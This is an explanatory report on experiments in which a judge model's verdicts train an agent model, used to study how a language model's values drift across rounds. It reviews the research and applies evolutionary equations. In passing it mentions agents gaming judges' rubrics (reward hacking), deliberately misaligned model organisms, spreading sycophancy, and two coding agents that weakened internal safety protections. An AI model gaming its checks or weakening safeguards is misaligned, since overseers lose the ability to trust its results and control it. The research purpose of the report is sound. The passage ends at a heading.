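# Designing Agent–Judge Experiments to Study Value Drift in Self-Improving AI

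## What an agent–judge loop is and what it is meant to show

An agent–judge loop trains a language model, the agent, using a judge's evaluations of its answers. The agent answers a set of prompts. The judge scores the answers or picks the ones it prefers, and these judgments determine what the agent trains on next. The judge can be a separate model, a copy of the agent, or the agent itself with different instructions. One pass through answering, judging and training is called a round.

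Most people who build such loops want a more capable model without paying humans to grade its work. A smaller group of researchers uses them to study a risk. AI systems already write and grade some of the material used to train their successors. If that share grows, whatever a judge favours could build up from one version to the next without anybody choosing it. A small loop is a better way to test this than waiting through many generations of large commercial models, because a researcher can run the process in miniature many times and change one condition at a time.

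### One round

Suppose a prompt offers the agent a choice between a certain 50 dollars and a coin toss that pays 120 dollars or nothing, and asks which it would take and why. The agent answers six times. Language models pick their words partly at random, so the answers differ. Say three take the certain money and three take the toss. The judge then keeps two of the six. Its instructions may ask only for the better answers, without mentioning risk. But the coin-toss answers include a calculation showing that the toss is worth 60 dollars on average, and this judge tends to favour neat calculations, so it keeps two coin-toss answers.

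The agent then trains on those two answers, along with the answers the judge kept for every other prompt. Before the next round, the researcher asks the agent a separate set of questions that are never used in training and counts how often it gambles. If the share has risen from 50% to 60%, the next round starts from a pool in which more of the answers choose the gamble.

The example is invented, but its procedure is close to that of *value dynamics*, a project from July 2026 that one researcher completed in five weeks. It used two small open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B. The agent wrote six candidates per prompt, and the judge compared each with an alternative answer and kept the two it preferred. Between rounds, the project measured the share of risky choices again on held-out prompts.

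### Three ways to train on a verdict

The simplest update is to fine-tune the agent to reproduce, word by word, the answers the judge selected. The agent does not train on the rejected answers, so it gets no direct signal about what to avoid. *Value dynamics* uses this update.

Preference optimisation trains the agent on pairs of answers, one the judge preferred and one it rejected, and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. The usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), also penalises large departures from a reference copy of the agent.

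In reinforcement learning, the agent samples answers, the judge scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, used a variant called group relative policy optimisation, which compares each answer's score with the average for the agent's answers to the same prompt.

The amount of training in a round depends on the update method. With DPO, one round can use several thousand pairs. In reinforcement learning, the agent answers, receives scores and updates on every batch, and the batches in Simonds and colleagues' experiments held 64 items. Ten rounds of one experiment may therefore contain less training than a single round of another, so the number of rounds is a poor measure of how much pressure the judge has put on the agent.

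### What the experimenter can hold still

An agent–judge loop has four parts: the agent, the judge, the rubric (the written instructions the judge scores by) and the task set. Each part can stay fixed or change as the loop runs.

The judge matters most for studying values. A frozen judge applies the same standard from the first round to the last. Simonds and colleagues used one, starting both agent and judge from the model Qwen 2.5 7B but training only the agent. The judge saw only the final answer, so the agent's commentary could not affect its verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". The agent improved and then levelled off, and they thought this was probably because the judge had not changed. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes a method called Meta-Rewarding that addresses the same problem. A fixed judge stops giving useful feedback, and the agent learns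 to score well without doing the task (reward hacking). Meta-Rewarding therefore trains the judge too, and has the same model grade its own gradings.

That may well be the better way to produce a capable model, but it makes an experiment on values harder to interpret. If the agent and judge both change, a shift in the agent's choices could come from the agent following its judge more closely or from a change in the judge.

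The judge's rubric can matter as much as the judge model. Simonds and colleagues tried four wordings of the judge's instructions on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The agent found ways to cheat all but the most explicit wording. The researcher can fix the task set in advance or let a model write new problems during training. In the fullest version of their loop, the model wrote its own integration problems, attempted them and graded the results. When the training tasks change, the test questions have to stay the same, or a change in the questions will look like a change in the agent.

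A frozen agent makes a good control because it doesn't learn. A researcher can give it the test questions several times to find out how much the results vary without any training.

### From AI feedback to self-rewarding models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard way to make a language model helpful. Developers have people compare answers, train a reward model to predict their preferences, and then train the language model against that reward model. Human comparisons are slow and expensive. In 2022 Anthropic published Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and a model's preferences replace people's for part of the training. By 2023 researchers were also running preference training in repeated rounds, with a separate reward model that stayed fixed.

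In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) removed the separate reward model and had the model grade its own answers. They first fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade one. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each out of five on an additive rubric, with a point for relevance, another for covering a substantial part of the question, and so on up to expert quality. Because the scores were noisy, the model graded every answer three times and the researchers averaged the results. They paired the best and worst answers to each prompt, discarded ties, and trained the model on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), using 3,964 pairs in the first round and 6,942 in the next. The same model was both agent and judge, so training could change both roles. In the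 main experiments, the rubric stayed fixed and a frozen model wrote the new prompts.

The results made the idea popular. On the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, where GPT-4 is the judge, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.94% to 15.38% and then to 20.44%. Its grading also came closer to human rankings. Its mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve, which Yuan and colleagues took as a sign that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. The paper describes three iterations, but the first is ordinary fine-tuning on the seed examples, so the model went through the judged loop only twice.

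This design assumes, as *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) explains, that each round makes the model a better judge as well as a better writer, which improves the next round's data. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) identified one way this can fail. Over the rounds, the answers the model prefers and the answers it rejects grow more alike. DPO learns from the difference between them, so the training signal fades. The paper proposes taking the rejected answers from the original model to preserve the contrast. Anyone using such a loop to study values has to account for this problem, because a value that stops changing in later rounds may have settled, or the training signal may have become too weak to change it.

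Yuan and colleagues asked whether the model became better at following instructions and at grading. Some months earlier, another group had raised the separate question of whether a model's values change in the process.

### The 2023 agenda and value drift

In *Supervising AIs Improving AIs*, Pope, Dudney and Engeler (2023) set out a research agenda that grew from their work in SERI MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment researchers. They expected each generation of AI to help shape the training of the next, and they wanted methods for keeping this process under control over many generations.

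They distinguished two ways to improve a model, better training algorithms and better training data, and tentatively judged better data the riskier. They argued that most of a model's behaviour comes from its data, whereas a new architecture or optimiser is unlikely to favour one set of values over another. Changing the algorithm also seemed unlikely to wreck existing alignment techniques. And AIs were much closer to automating data work, since they could already curate text about as well as people but were still far from human level at AI research.

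The main example of what could go wrong is a feedback loop. A model with a slight bias against some demographic group is asked to clean a training set by removing "factually implausible" texts. It removes a few too many favourable texts about the group and keeps a few too many hostile ones. The next model trains on the result, ends up slightly more biased than the first, and cleans the next set. Any mild preference that affects what a model keeps could grow in the same way, including a preference for one style of prose.

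The agenda included "preventing value drift during multiple, iterated steps of self-retraining". Pope and colleagues distinguished first-order values, a model's ability to satisfy people's preferences within one interaction, from second-order values, its ability to keep doing so as training continues. Ordinary training rewards first-order values but provides little feedback on second-order values. Pope and colleagues planned a benchmark to test whether models can predict and assess changes to their own values, and a way to compare a model's behaviour before and after training without deciding in advance what to look for.

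In the later experiments, a value is a stable tendency to prefer some outcomes to others, which researchers measure from a model's choices on a fixed set of test questions. Value drift is an unintended change in a model's values over rounds that is larger than measurement noise. It is not drift when a developer trains a model to be more cautious and it becomes more cautious, or when noise makes the same model gamble on 48% of the questions one day and 51% the next.

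Drift also differs from loss of ability, because a model that has drifted can still work out what the coin toss is worth as well as before, but it chooses differently. Pope and colleagues did see a similarity between drift and catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills when it trains on new problems. In both cases, many updates that each look sensible add up to a bad result.

### How far AI now takes part in building AI

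The remark in the 2023 argument that language models were far from human level at AI research has aged quickly. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

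A second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed in November. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the report's main figures. Working without help, agents in October completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Success varied considerably with the kind of work, with rates of 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise may not be due to greater ability alone.

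According to OpenAI, its staff still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue and whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the months before the September report needed at least one human intervention. The company also wrote that it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors themselves.

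One generation of AI does influence the next, but the process looks different from six answers to a question about a coin toss. Much of that influence passes through code, experiments and monitoring, and people intervene along the way. It can also affect safeguards. According to an October incident report from OpenAI, cited by EconoTimes, two internal coding agents had weakened protections against problematic AI behaviour. An agent in a typical small loop has no access to such systems.

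### Small loops as model organisms

Experiments of this kind use what alignment researchers, borrowing a term from biology, call a model organism, which is an AI system built or chosen so that a failure expected in other systems can be studied under controlled conditions. The agents in *value dynamics* are model organisms that were first fine-tuned to seek risk or to produce insecure code, because those tendencies are easy to count. Other model organisms develop their failure during more ordinary training.

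A four-billion-parameter model's preference for coin tosses matters little in itself. Studying how it grows or shrinks under a judge is useful only if a much larger system's values would change in some of the same ways. The difference in size alone could prevent a small loop's result from counting as evidence about a larger one. Simonds and colleagues left open whether, as models become more capable, their skill at exploiting judges grows faster than the judges' skill at catching them. If it does, a loop that stays stable with seven billion parameters could fail with many more, and running the small loop for longer would not reveal this.

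## How a judge's choices move a model's values

In the coin-toss example, the judge picked answers for their neat arithmetic, and the agent also learned from the gambling that came with it. Animal breeders know this effect well. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, choosing them only for tameness, and within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) retells this story and argues that the same process occurs in language models. Training that rewards one property of an answer also spreads other properties that tend to come with it, which the paper calls hitchhiker traits.

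If values can hitchhike, spreading because they are correlated with traits the judge selects for, then the equations geneticists use for selection should apply to them. *Value dynamics* tests this with the Price equation and the breeder's equation.

### The Price equation

George Price published his equation in 1970. It splits the change in a population's average trait into two parts. Selection is the part that comes from some individuals leaving more offspring than others. Transmission is the part that comes from offspring differing from their parents. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it as

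ΔE(z) = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is a parent's trait, and Δz is its offspring's trait minus the parent's. The fitness w is the parent's share of the next generation divided by its share of the present one. E is the average over the parents, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together.

Each parent counts towards the next generation in proportion to its fitness, so the offspring's average is E(w(z + Δz)). Subtracting the parents' average, E(z), leaves E(wz) − E(z) + E(wΔz). Because shares add up to one, fitness averages 1, so E(wz) − E(z) equals E(wz) − E(w)E(z), which is the covariance of w and z.

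In an agent–judge loop, the candidate answers to a prompt are the parents. Suppose each gamble scores 1 and each certain-money answer scores 0, so a pool with three of each averages 0.5. The judge keeps two answers, both gambles. Each goes from one-sixth of the pool to half of that prompt's training data, so its fitness is 3, while the other four answers have a fitness of 0. The average of fitness times score (wz) is (3 + 3)/6 = 1, and subtracting the pool's average score of 0.5 gives a covariance of 0.5. For this prompt, the judge has moved the average score from 0.5 to 1. If the agent gambles less often after training than the answers it trained on, the shortfall is counted in the transmission term.

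Gardner stresses that the equation is an identity, true of any two groups whatever caused the difference between them, so none of this is a prediction. Some critics have compared it to a footballer's plan to win by scoring more goals than the other team. Gardner answers that a child learning the game does need to know this, and that the equation's real use is to define selection exactly. With that definition, a researcher studying a loop at least knows what to measure.

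### The same accounting in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning shifts the probabilities of answers instead of keeping some and discarding the rest, so Soubki and colleagues defined an answer's fitness as its probability after an update divided by its probability before. For a trait that anyone can judge from the text alone, such as flattery, the transmission term is then zero and selection accounts for all of the change, because an answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

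They tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, using multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt in the main conditions included a suggestion from "another person", and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The suggestion was right 10% to 90% of the time, depending on the condition. The trait was sycophancy, which they measured by how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when it was suggested than when a different wrong answer was suggested.

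When the suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, sycophancy finished near zero. The example question has four options, so a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, and following it earns no extra reward. At 50% and above, some runs ended up following almost every wrong suggestion, even though suggestions were not part of the reward. Soubki and colleagues added up the covariances over 100 updates and compared the total with a direct measurement on fresh answers. Averaged over three seeds, the two differed by less than 0.016 in every condition.

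A second experiment tracked 15 features inside a two-billion-parameter model as it learned to solve arithmetic word problems. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into more interpretable pieces. The covariance had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured change from one update to the next. Features associated with correct answers at the start generally became stronger, and those associated with wrong answers generally weakened. Most of this happened in the first three to five updates, while accuracy kept improving after that.

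These results are good, but they only test how well the method accounts for updates that have already happened. This version calculates fitness by comparing the model before and after an update, so the fitness isn't available until the update is over. Soubki and colleagues call their method accounting and say that forecasting would need further assumptions. To predict where a round will lead, a researcher has to estimate fitness from something available before training starts, such as the judge's scores in an agent–judge loop.

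### From the breeder's equation to spread and agreement

Breeders do make forecasts. They start with the selection differential, S, which Walsh (2023), in *Short-Term Selection Response*, defines as the average of the selected parents minus the average of the whole population. The response, R, is the change in the next generation's average. The breeder's equation connects the two:

R = h²S

Heritability, h², is the fraction of the parents' advantage that their offspring inherit. If a farmer breeds from sheep 10 kg heavier than the flock's average and the heritability of weight is 0.3, the next generation should be about 3 kg heavier than that average.

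*Value dynamics* uses the simplest version, in which the agent's next value equals the average value of the answers the judge kept, so heritability is 1. This is a reasonable guess for an agent that learns by copying those answers word for word, but an agent trained only lightly on them would not move all the way to that average.

To forecast S itself, the project uses two measurements. Spread is the standard deviation of the value among the candidate answers. Agreement is the correlation between the judge's preferences and the value. Their product is the forecast:

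average of kept answers − average of pool ≈ spread × agreement

This is close to the selection term of the Price equation, because a covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. Gardner expresses Darwin's argument similarly, as variation in a trait multiplied by the slope that links the trait to fitness. If all the candidates gamble, or if the judge's preferences are unrelated to gambling, the product is zero and selection has no effect on the value.

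The product should include a constant for how selective the judge is. Breeders call this constant the selection intensity, and it is almost 1 when a judge keeps two answers out of six. If the judge's scores are normally distributed, the best of six answers lies on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean and the second best 0.64. These figures come from standard tables, not the project's data. Their average is 0.95, so leaving out the constant changes the forecast by only about 5%. The constant would be 1.27 if the judge kept one answer in six and 0.70 if it kept three, so forecasts for other selection rules need to include it.

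Both measurements are taken within each prompt's pool and then averaged. This matters because an agent's overall value doesn't show whether its answers to the same prompt differ. An agent that gambles half the time on every prompt has a value of 0.50, and so does an agent that always gambles on half of the prompts and never on the others. The judge can move only the first agent, whose pools each offer a choice between gambling and not gambling, because the second agent's six answers to any one prompt are all alike.

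### What the value dynamics project found

Both values the researcher gave the agents came from earlier work. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code or make high-risk decisions. The models could sometimes recognise and describe what they had learned to do.

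The risk value is a count of choices. To measure insecure code, the researcher asked the agent three fixed questions about its coding habits, and the agent's frozen base model scored how insecure the replies sounded, from 0 to 1. This score tracks how the agent describes itself, which could change without any change in the code it writes.

The loops differed in who judged, where the candidate answers came from and what the judge compared them with. The source of the candidates matters because the forecast starts from the average of the candidate pool. If another model writes some of the answers, the agent's value can move towards that other model's value even if the judge has no preference.

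| What the rule forecasts | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The value after one more round (340 rounds) | average error 0.081 | 0.128 if nothing changes |
| The kept answers' average minus the pool's (367 rounds) | R² of 0.80 | – |
| The final value, from first-round measurements | average error 0.118 | 0.431 if nothing changes |

For predictions one round ahead, the rule removes only a little over a third of the error that comes from assuming no change. Assuming no change gives an average error of 0.128, which is how far the value moved in a typical round, and the rule's average error is 0.081. Some of the remaining error must be noise that no rule could predict, because the researcher estimated the value from a limited number of sampled answers.

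An R² of 0.80 means that spread times agreement accounted for 80% of the variation in the selection difference. The Price equation is an identity, and anyone with the judge's scores and each candidate's value can calculate that difference directly by looking up which answers the judge kept. The result is useful because it shows that two averages preserve most of this information, but it does not yet show that they can predict future changes.

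The rule's real test is forecasting whole runs. The researcher measured spread, agreement and the make-up of the pool in the first round, held those numbers fixed and applied the rule repeatedly. The average error was 0.100 one round ahead and 0.130 four rounds ahead. Assuming no change gave errors of 0.31 and 0.43, so most of the movement happened in the first round.

Still, "nothing changes" is an easy forecast to beat when runs move so far. Their final values had a standard deviation of 0.370, and the largest possible on a scale from 0 to 1 is about 0.5, so many runs must have finished well towards one end or the other. Someone who knew only which way the judge leaned might also have done quite well by guessing that each run would go most of the way in that direction. That guess would be a fairer baseline for the next experiment.

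The project also simulated runs with random noise in the researcher's measurement of the value, in how far the judge's picks depart from spread times agreement, and in how far training misses the kept average. The simulated runs behaved much like the real ones. They changed direction 1.22 times per run, compared with 1.20 in the real runs, and their final values had a standard deviation of 0.387, compared with 0.370. The 80% prediction bands contained 89% of the observed final values, so the bands were, if anything, too wide.

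### A worked example

Suppose an agent gambles on half of its answers to every prompt, and the judge's agreement with gambling stays at 0.3. The standard deviation of a yes/no value with share p is √(p(1 − p)), so the spread here starts at 0.50. The judge has only a modest preference for gambling, since from a pool with three gambles it keeps 1.3 on average, where a random pick would keep one.

| Round | Value before | Spread | Change (0.3 × spread) | Value after |
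|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.91 |

Over three rounds, a judge that mildly favors gambles raises the share of answers in which the agent gambles from half to nine in ten. The increase shrinks each round because cautious answers become rarer, so the judge has fewer chances to choose a gamble over a cautious answer.

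Textbook forecasts often leave this out. In LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection*, if the selection differential S and heritability h² stay constant, the average shifts by n·h²·S after n generations. Here, this gives 0.65, 0.80 and 0.95, and then 1.10, which is impossible for a share. But over three rounds the two methods differ by only 0.04, which may be one reason frozen first-round numbers worked well in such short runs.

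The version with an updated spread also fails if it runs for long enough. Starting from 0.91, it gives just under 1.00 and then slightly above 1. The formula for the spread assumes an unlimited supply of answers, but the judge sees only six at a time. When 91% of answers gamble, more than half of all pools contain only gambles. The judge's choice has no effect in those pools, so a real run would approach 1 more slowly than the formula predicts.

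Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, proved a general version of this pattern. In their model, a curator sees K samples and picks one, with a probability that grows with its reward r, and the next model trains only on the picks. They showed that

E(eʳ) after a round ≥ E(eʳ) before + ((K − 1)/K) × Var(eʳ)/eʳ*

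where r* is the highest reward the original model could reach. Reward rises fastest when the samples differ most in reward. As it rises, the differences shrink, and in the end they vanish. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) found that expected reward, in the same exponential form, still goes up each round when the curators' tastes vary.

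The theorem implies that, in the limit, the loop produces only the original model's highest-reward answers, in their original proportions to one another. This can change the model's values. If only gambles can earn the top reward, cautious answers disappear, however slightly the curator prefers gambles, whereas both kinds remain if both can earn it. When cautious answers can't earn the top reward, a slightly biased judge and a strongly biased one would therefore lead to the same result at different speeds. Real loops don't meet the theorem's conditions, which include a fixed reward and a model that can learn any distribution perfectly, but the theorem still gives reason to doubt that a mild bias must have a mild effect.

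### Restoring the spread and replacing the judge

If spread and agreement drive the change, a researcher should be able to steer a run by altering either one. The *value dynamics* project tried altering each once.

In one run, the candidate answers in the pool had become so alike that the value was stuck, even though the judge still had a preference. The researcher added answers from the base model to the pool, which gave the judge a choice again, and the value began to move in the direction the judge favoured.

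Developers often mix original data into each round of training to keep a model from drifting. Adding fresh answers looks similar, but it can increase drift. Ferbach and colleagues found that mixing in original data limits how far the model can move from that data, although reward still ends up higher than at the start. In their set-up the original data goes straight into training, whereas in the *value dynamics* run the added answers went to the judge first. If the judge is biased, more varied answers give it more opportunity to select the ones that fit its bias.

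The other experiment replaced the judge partway through a run. Under a base-model judge, the model had climbed almost to the top of the risk scale. The researcher then swapped in an oracle, a fixed rule that always preferred the least risky answers, which set the agreement to −1. The model then moved back down the scale.

Even a perfect opposing judge may shift a model's value slowly at first. Suppose the agent gambles on 95% of its answers, independently of one another, and its next gambling rate equals the share of gambles among the answers the judge keeps. About 73% of six-answer pools then contain only gambles. Under this judge, the gambling rate falls from 95% to 85%, then to 58%, then to 12%. The first round changes little because there are few cautious answers to choose, and each later round has more. Someone who stopped after one round might wrongly conclude that the value had become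 hard to shift.

Each intervention was tested in only one run. Both results went the way the equations suggest, which is encouraging, but one run can't show how often an intervention would work or how accurate the forecast would usually be.

### When agreement changes

In genetics, the response to selection is also easier to predict over a short run. *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a chapter on the breeder's equation, describes the response as reasonably predictable after one generation but much less so after several, because selection changes the variation it depends on. Walsh (2016), in *Univariate and Multivariate Selection*, goes further, writing that the starting variances lose essentially all their predictive power in the long term.

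Spread is the easier half of this problem because a researcher can recalculate it as the value moves. Agreement caused most of the remaining forecast error in *value dynamics*. It is a correlation within one set of answers, and training keeps changing the answers.

The coin-toss judge shows how this can happen. It agreed with gambling because it favoured answers with calculations, and at first those were mostly the answers that gambled. Suppose that after two rounds the agent calculates in every answer, including those that take the certain money. The judge favours calculations as much as before, but this no longer leads it to prefer the gambles, so agreement drops towards zero. If the agent then writes its most careful calculations in defence of the safe choice, agreement turns negative. Freezing the judge therefore does not guarantee a constant pressure on values.

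The breeder's equation does not cover such cases. As *The ‘algebra of evolution’* explains, the equation assumes that the trait itself causes fitness, or that the forecast includes every correlated trait that does. A farmer who selects sheep by weight can come close to meeting this condition. The oracle in the second intervention met it, since it chose by risk alone. An ordinary judge, asked only for the better answer, responds to the whole text, and nobody has a complete list of the features that affect its choice.

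The training method may also change the result. A rule based on the average of the kept answers makes most sense when the agent copies those answers, as it did in every *value dynamics* run. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that different preference-optimisation algorithms produced different values in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models from the same preference data. For those methods, knowing what the judge preferred would not be enough to predict how the agent's values would change.

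Chance can also change what a model writes. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) analyzes a simple word-frequency model that retrains on its own unfiltered output, with no judge. The expected share of any form of text stays the same from one generation to the next, but the actual share changes randomly, and rare forms can disappear. A form with a 5% share has about a 13% chance of being absent from a sample of 40. Geneticists call this random change drift, a narrower meaning than the one in "value drift". In a loop with a judge, these random changes also affect the pool the judge chooses from next, and so can change the agreement.

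In one set of *value dynamics* runs that differed only in their seed, the value rose in some runs and fell in others. The researcher attributed the split to changes in agreement during the runs. Agreement may have started near zero, and a few chance picks may then have tied gambling to something the judge liked in some runs and to something it disliked in others. If so, a forecast that holds agreement at its first-round value would predict that all of these runs stay near the middle, and a researcher who looked only at their average would expect the same. Results also varied by seed in the sycophancy experiment, where only two of three seeds learned to follow wrong suggestions when the suggestions in training were right 90% of the time.

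## Measuring how far goals have shifted

If a value can rise in one run and fall in another that differs only in its seed, researchers have to check whether chance could explain a shift as large as the one they see. The shift may also have nothing to do with values. Training changes an agent's vocabulary, answer length and arithmetic skill, and a poor measure will record any of these changes as a new goal.

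### What a measure has to do

A useful measure gives a direction as well as a size. The share of questions on which the agent gambles gives both, since a rise from 50% to 60% means more gambling. Fadli (2025), in *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models*, proposed a measure that gives only a size. A classifier sorts a model's answers into five kinds of behaviour, and the paper defines "ethical entropy" as

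S = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of answers in each class. S is zero whenever all the answers fall into one class, whichever class that is. A model that behaved badly every time would score the same as one that behaved well every time. Fadli found an average of 0.70 in models with little alignment training and 0.12 in instruction-tuned ones. The tuned models therefore behave more uniformly, but only the class shares can show whether they behave better.

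The change also has to exceed noise. Fadli's alert system samples 50 answers to each new prompt and raises an alarm if S has moved by more than 0.001 since the previous prompt. If all 50 answers to one prompt fall into the same class, and just one of the 50 answers to the next prompt falls into a different class, S rises from 0 to 0.098, nearly a hundred times the threshold.

Changes in wording are harder to deal with because they can be both large and real. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define a model's language drift as

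LD(π) = E[ KL( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ]

Here π is the model, x is a prompt, P is the distribution of human language, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another. The average is over prompts. They proved that reinforcement learning on correct final answers sets no upper limit on this drift, since the reward doesn't depend on how the model words its reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning does limit the drift, because it pulls the model towards a fixed body of text. This gives less protection to a loop that fine-tunes on selected answers, because its training text changes every round.

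In one set of experiments, language drifted most when the task was new to the base model, and separate runs from the same model on the same data produced different writing styles. Two agents can therefore write quite differently and still have the same values.

Words can also change their meaning. In one problem, a model in that paper confused the cost of grooming a dog with the cost of the dog itself. Pope's 2023 agenda called this semantic drift and suggested tying concepts to stable references outside the model. A choice between two sums of money leaves less room for such drift than an essay on being careful.

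A loss of skill can also look like a change in values. Suppose an agent gambles on 80% of questions because it works out the average payoff, and training then damages its arithmetic so badly that it answers at random. Its gambling rate falls to 50%, which looks like new caution. A few questions with an obviously better option, such as a guaranteed $60 or a guaranteed $50, would reveal that it is answering at random.

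### Fitting a utility to choices

Counting gambles works for one value that the researcher has picked in advance. To put many outcomes on a single scale, researchers fit a utility, a number for how strongly the model favours each outcome. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed models two outcomes at a time, had them answer only "A" or "B", and repeated each question with the order swapped. They assumed that each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average μ with standard deviation σ. The chance that a model picks x over y is then

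P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns a gap in standard deviations into a probability. A computer searches for the values of μ and σ that best reproduce the choices. Across 500 outcomes and 23 models, larger models had more consistent preferences. In the largest, the chance of finding a cycle, where a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, was below 1%.

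Take the certain 50 dollars and the coin toss again, and suppose the researcher asks the question 100 times in each order, before training and after three rounds. These invented figures give the share of answers that take the certain money:

| | Certain money listed first | Certain money listed second | Average | Utility gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 58% | 69% | 0.50 |
| After three rounds | 42% | 20% | 31% | −0.50 |

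The utility gap is the value at which Φ equals the average. It moves from 0.50 in favour of the certain money to 0.50 in favour of the toss, a shift of 1.0 towards gambling. With 200 answers per test, the standard error of that shift is about 0.13, so chance in the sampled answers can't explain it, though chance in the training might. Asking in both orders matters because this agent favours whichever option comes first. A researcher who listed the certain money first in the early test and second in the later one would see the share choosing it fall from 80% to 20%, which exaggerates the shift.

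The gap can grow between rounds even if the average utilities haven't moved. Suppose the agent instead ends up taking the certain money 93% of the time, which gives a gap of about 1.5. The two average utilities may have moved three times as far apart, or they may have stayed the same while the answers became less random. With only two outcomes, it is impossible to tell which happened, and a loop that makes answers more alike could well reduce the randomness. It is safer to compare the choice probabilities or the ranking of many outcomes.

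*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) gives another reason to trust preference rankings more than the size of the gaps between options. Moving an option's position in a menu, or adding a third option that was plainly worse, changed how strongly models preferred one option to another. The order stayed relatively stable, and the instability affected choices only when a model was close to indifferent. A move from 52% to 48% could therefore come from the layout of the question, so a move from 69% to 31% with the layout held constant is much stronger evidence of a real change.

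The main weakness is that a model's choices on a test may not predict much about what else it does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models and correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. In one version of the prompt, winning would fund an outcome the model had ranked highly, and in the other, one it had ranked low.

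Blind judges preferred the work done for the highly ranked outcome in 51.2% of the comparisons they decided (confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). The models could write better, since work produced under a direct instruction to make an effort won 76.8% of its comparisons. Attaching a harmful cause made the work worse.

Still, preferences might affect more than the quality of writing. Earlier research that Zhou and Ackerman cite found that models' preferences did match both their advice on donations and what they refused to do. A shift in fitted utilities is good evidence about choices like those on the test, so a researcher worried about an agent's investment decisions should include investment decisions in the test.

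### Composite indices

A composite index adds several signs of change into one number. The best example is the Goal Drift Index, which Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, developed to monitor self-improvement. In their experiment, Qwen3-8B repeatedly revised its answers to coding, mathematics and truthfulness tasks, with an assessment of the last answer included in each new prompt. The index is a weighted sum of four differences from the starting model's answers:

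| Component | What it compares | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers | 0.38 |
| Distributional | The overall distribution of embeddings across recent answers | 0.29 |
| Structural | Length, number of lines, lists, code blocks | 0.21 |
| Lexical | Word frequencies | 0.12 |

Sahoo and colleagues learned the weights by logistic regression from human labels of which answers had drifted. They ran three cycles on each of 18 calibration tasks, which gave 54 observations, and used them to set an alarm threshold of 0.44. In the main experiment, the index averaged 0.320 for code, 0.330 for mathematics and 0.354 for truthfulness, so they concluded that drift was under control. Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The number of calibration tasks is given as 18 in one place and six in another, and the share of main tasks that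 converged is given as both 27.5% and 91.5%.

A bigger problem is that none of the four components measures goals. The answers "I'd take the certain 50 dollars" and "I'd take the coin toss" have almost the same length and layout and share several words, so the index could be low although the choice has reversed. An agent that makes the same choice as before but explains it in a long bulleted list will score much higher. The lexical and structural components each run from 0 to 1 and have weights of 0.12 and 0.21, so completely new words and layout add 0.33 to the index even if the meaning stays the same. That is about the experiment's reported average for the whole index.

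Better answers raise the index as well. Code quality in the experiment rose from 0.672 to 0.795, and fixing a broken program necessarily changes its text. Learning the weights from human labels doesn't solve this, because the labels mark answers that changed substantially, whatever the reason. Word-level change is therefore weak evidence about goals. Researchers can use it to decide where to look, but they shouldn't use it to measure how far values have shifted.

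### What models say they value

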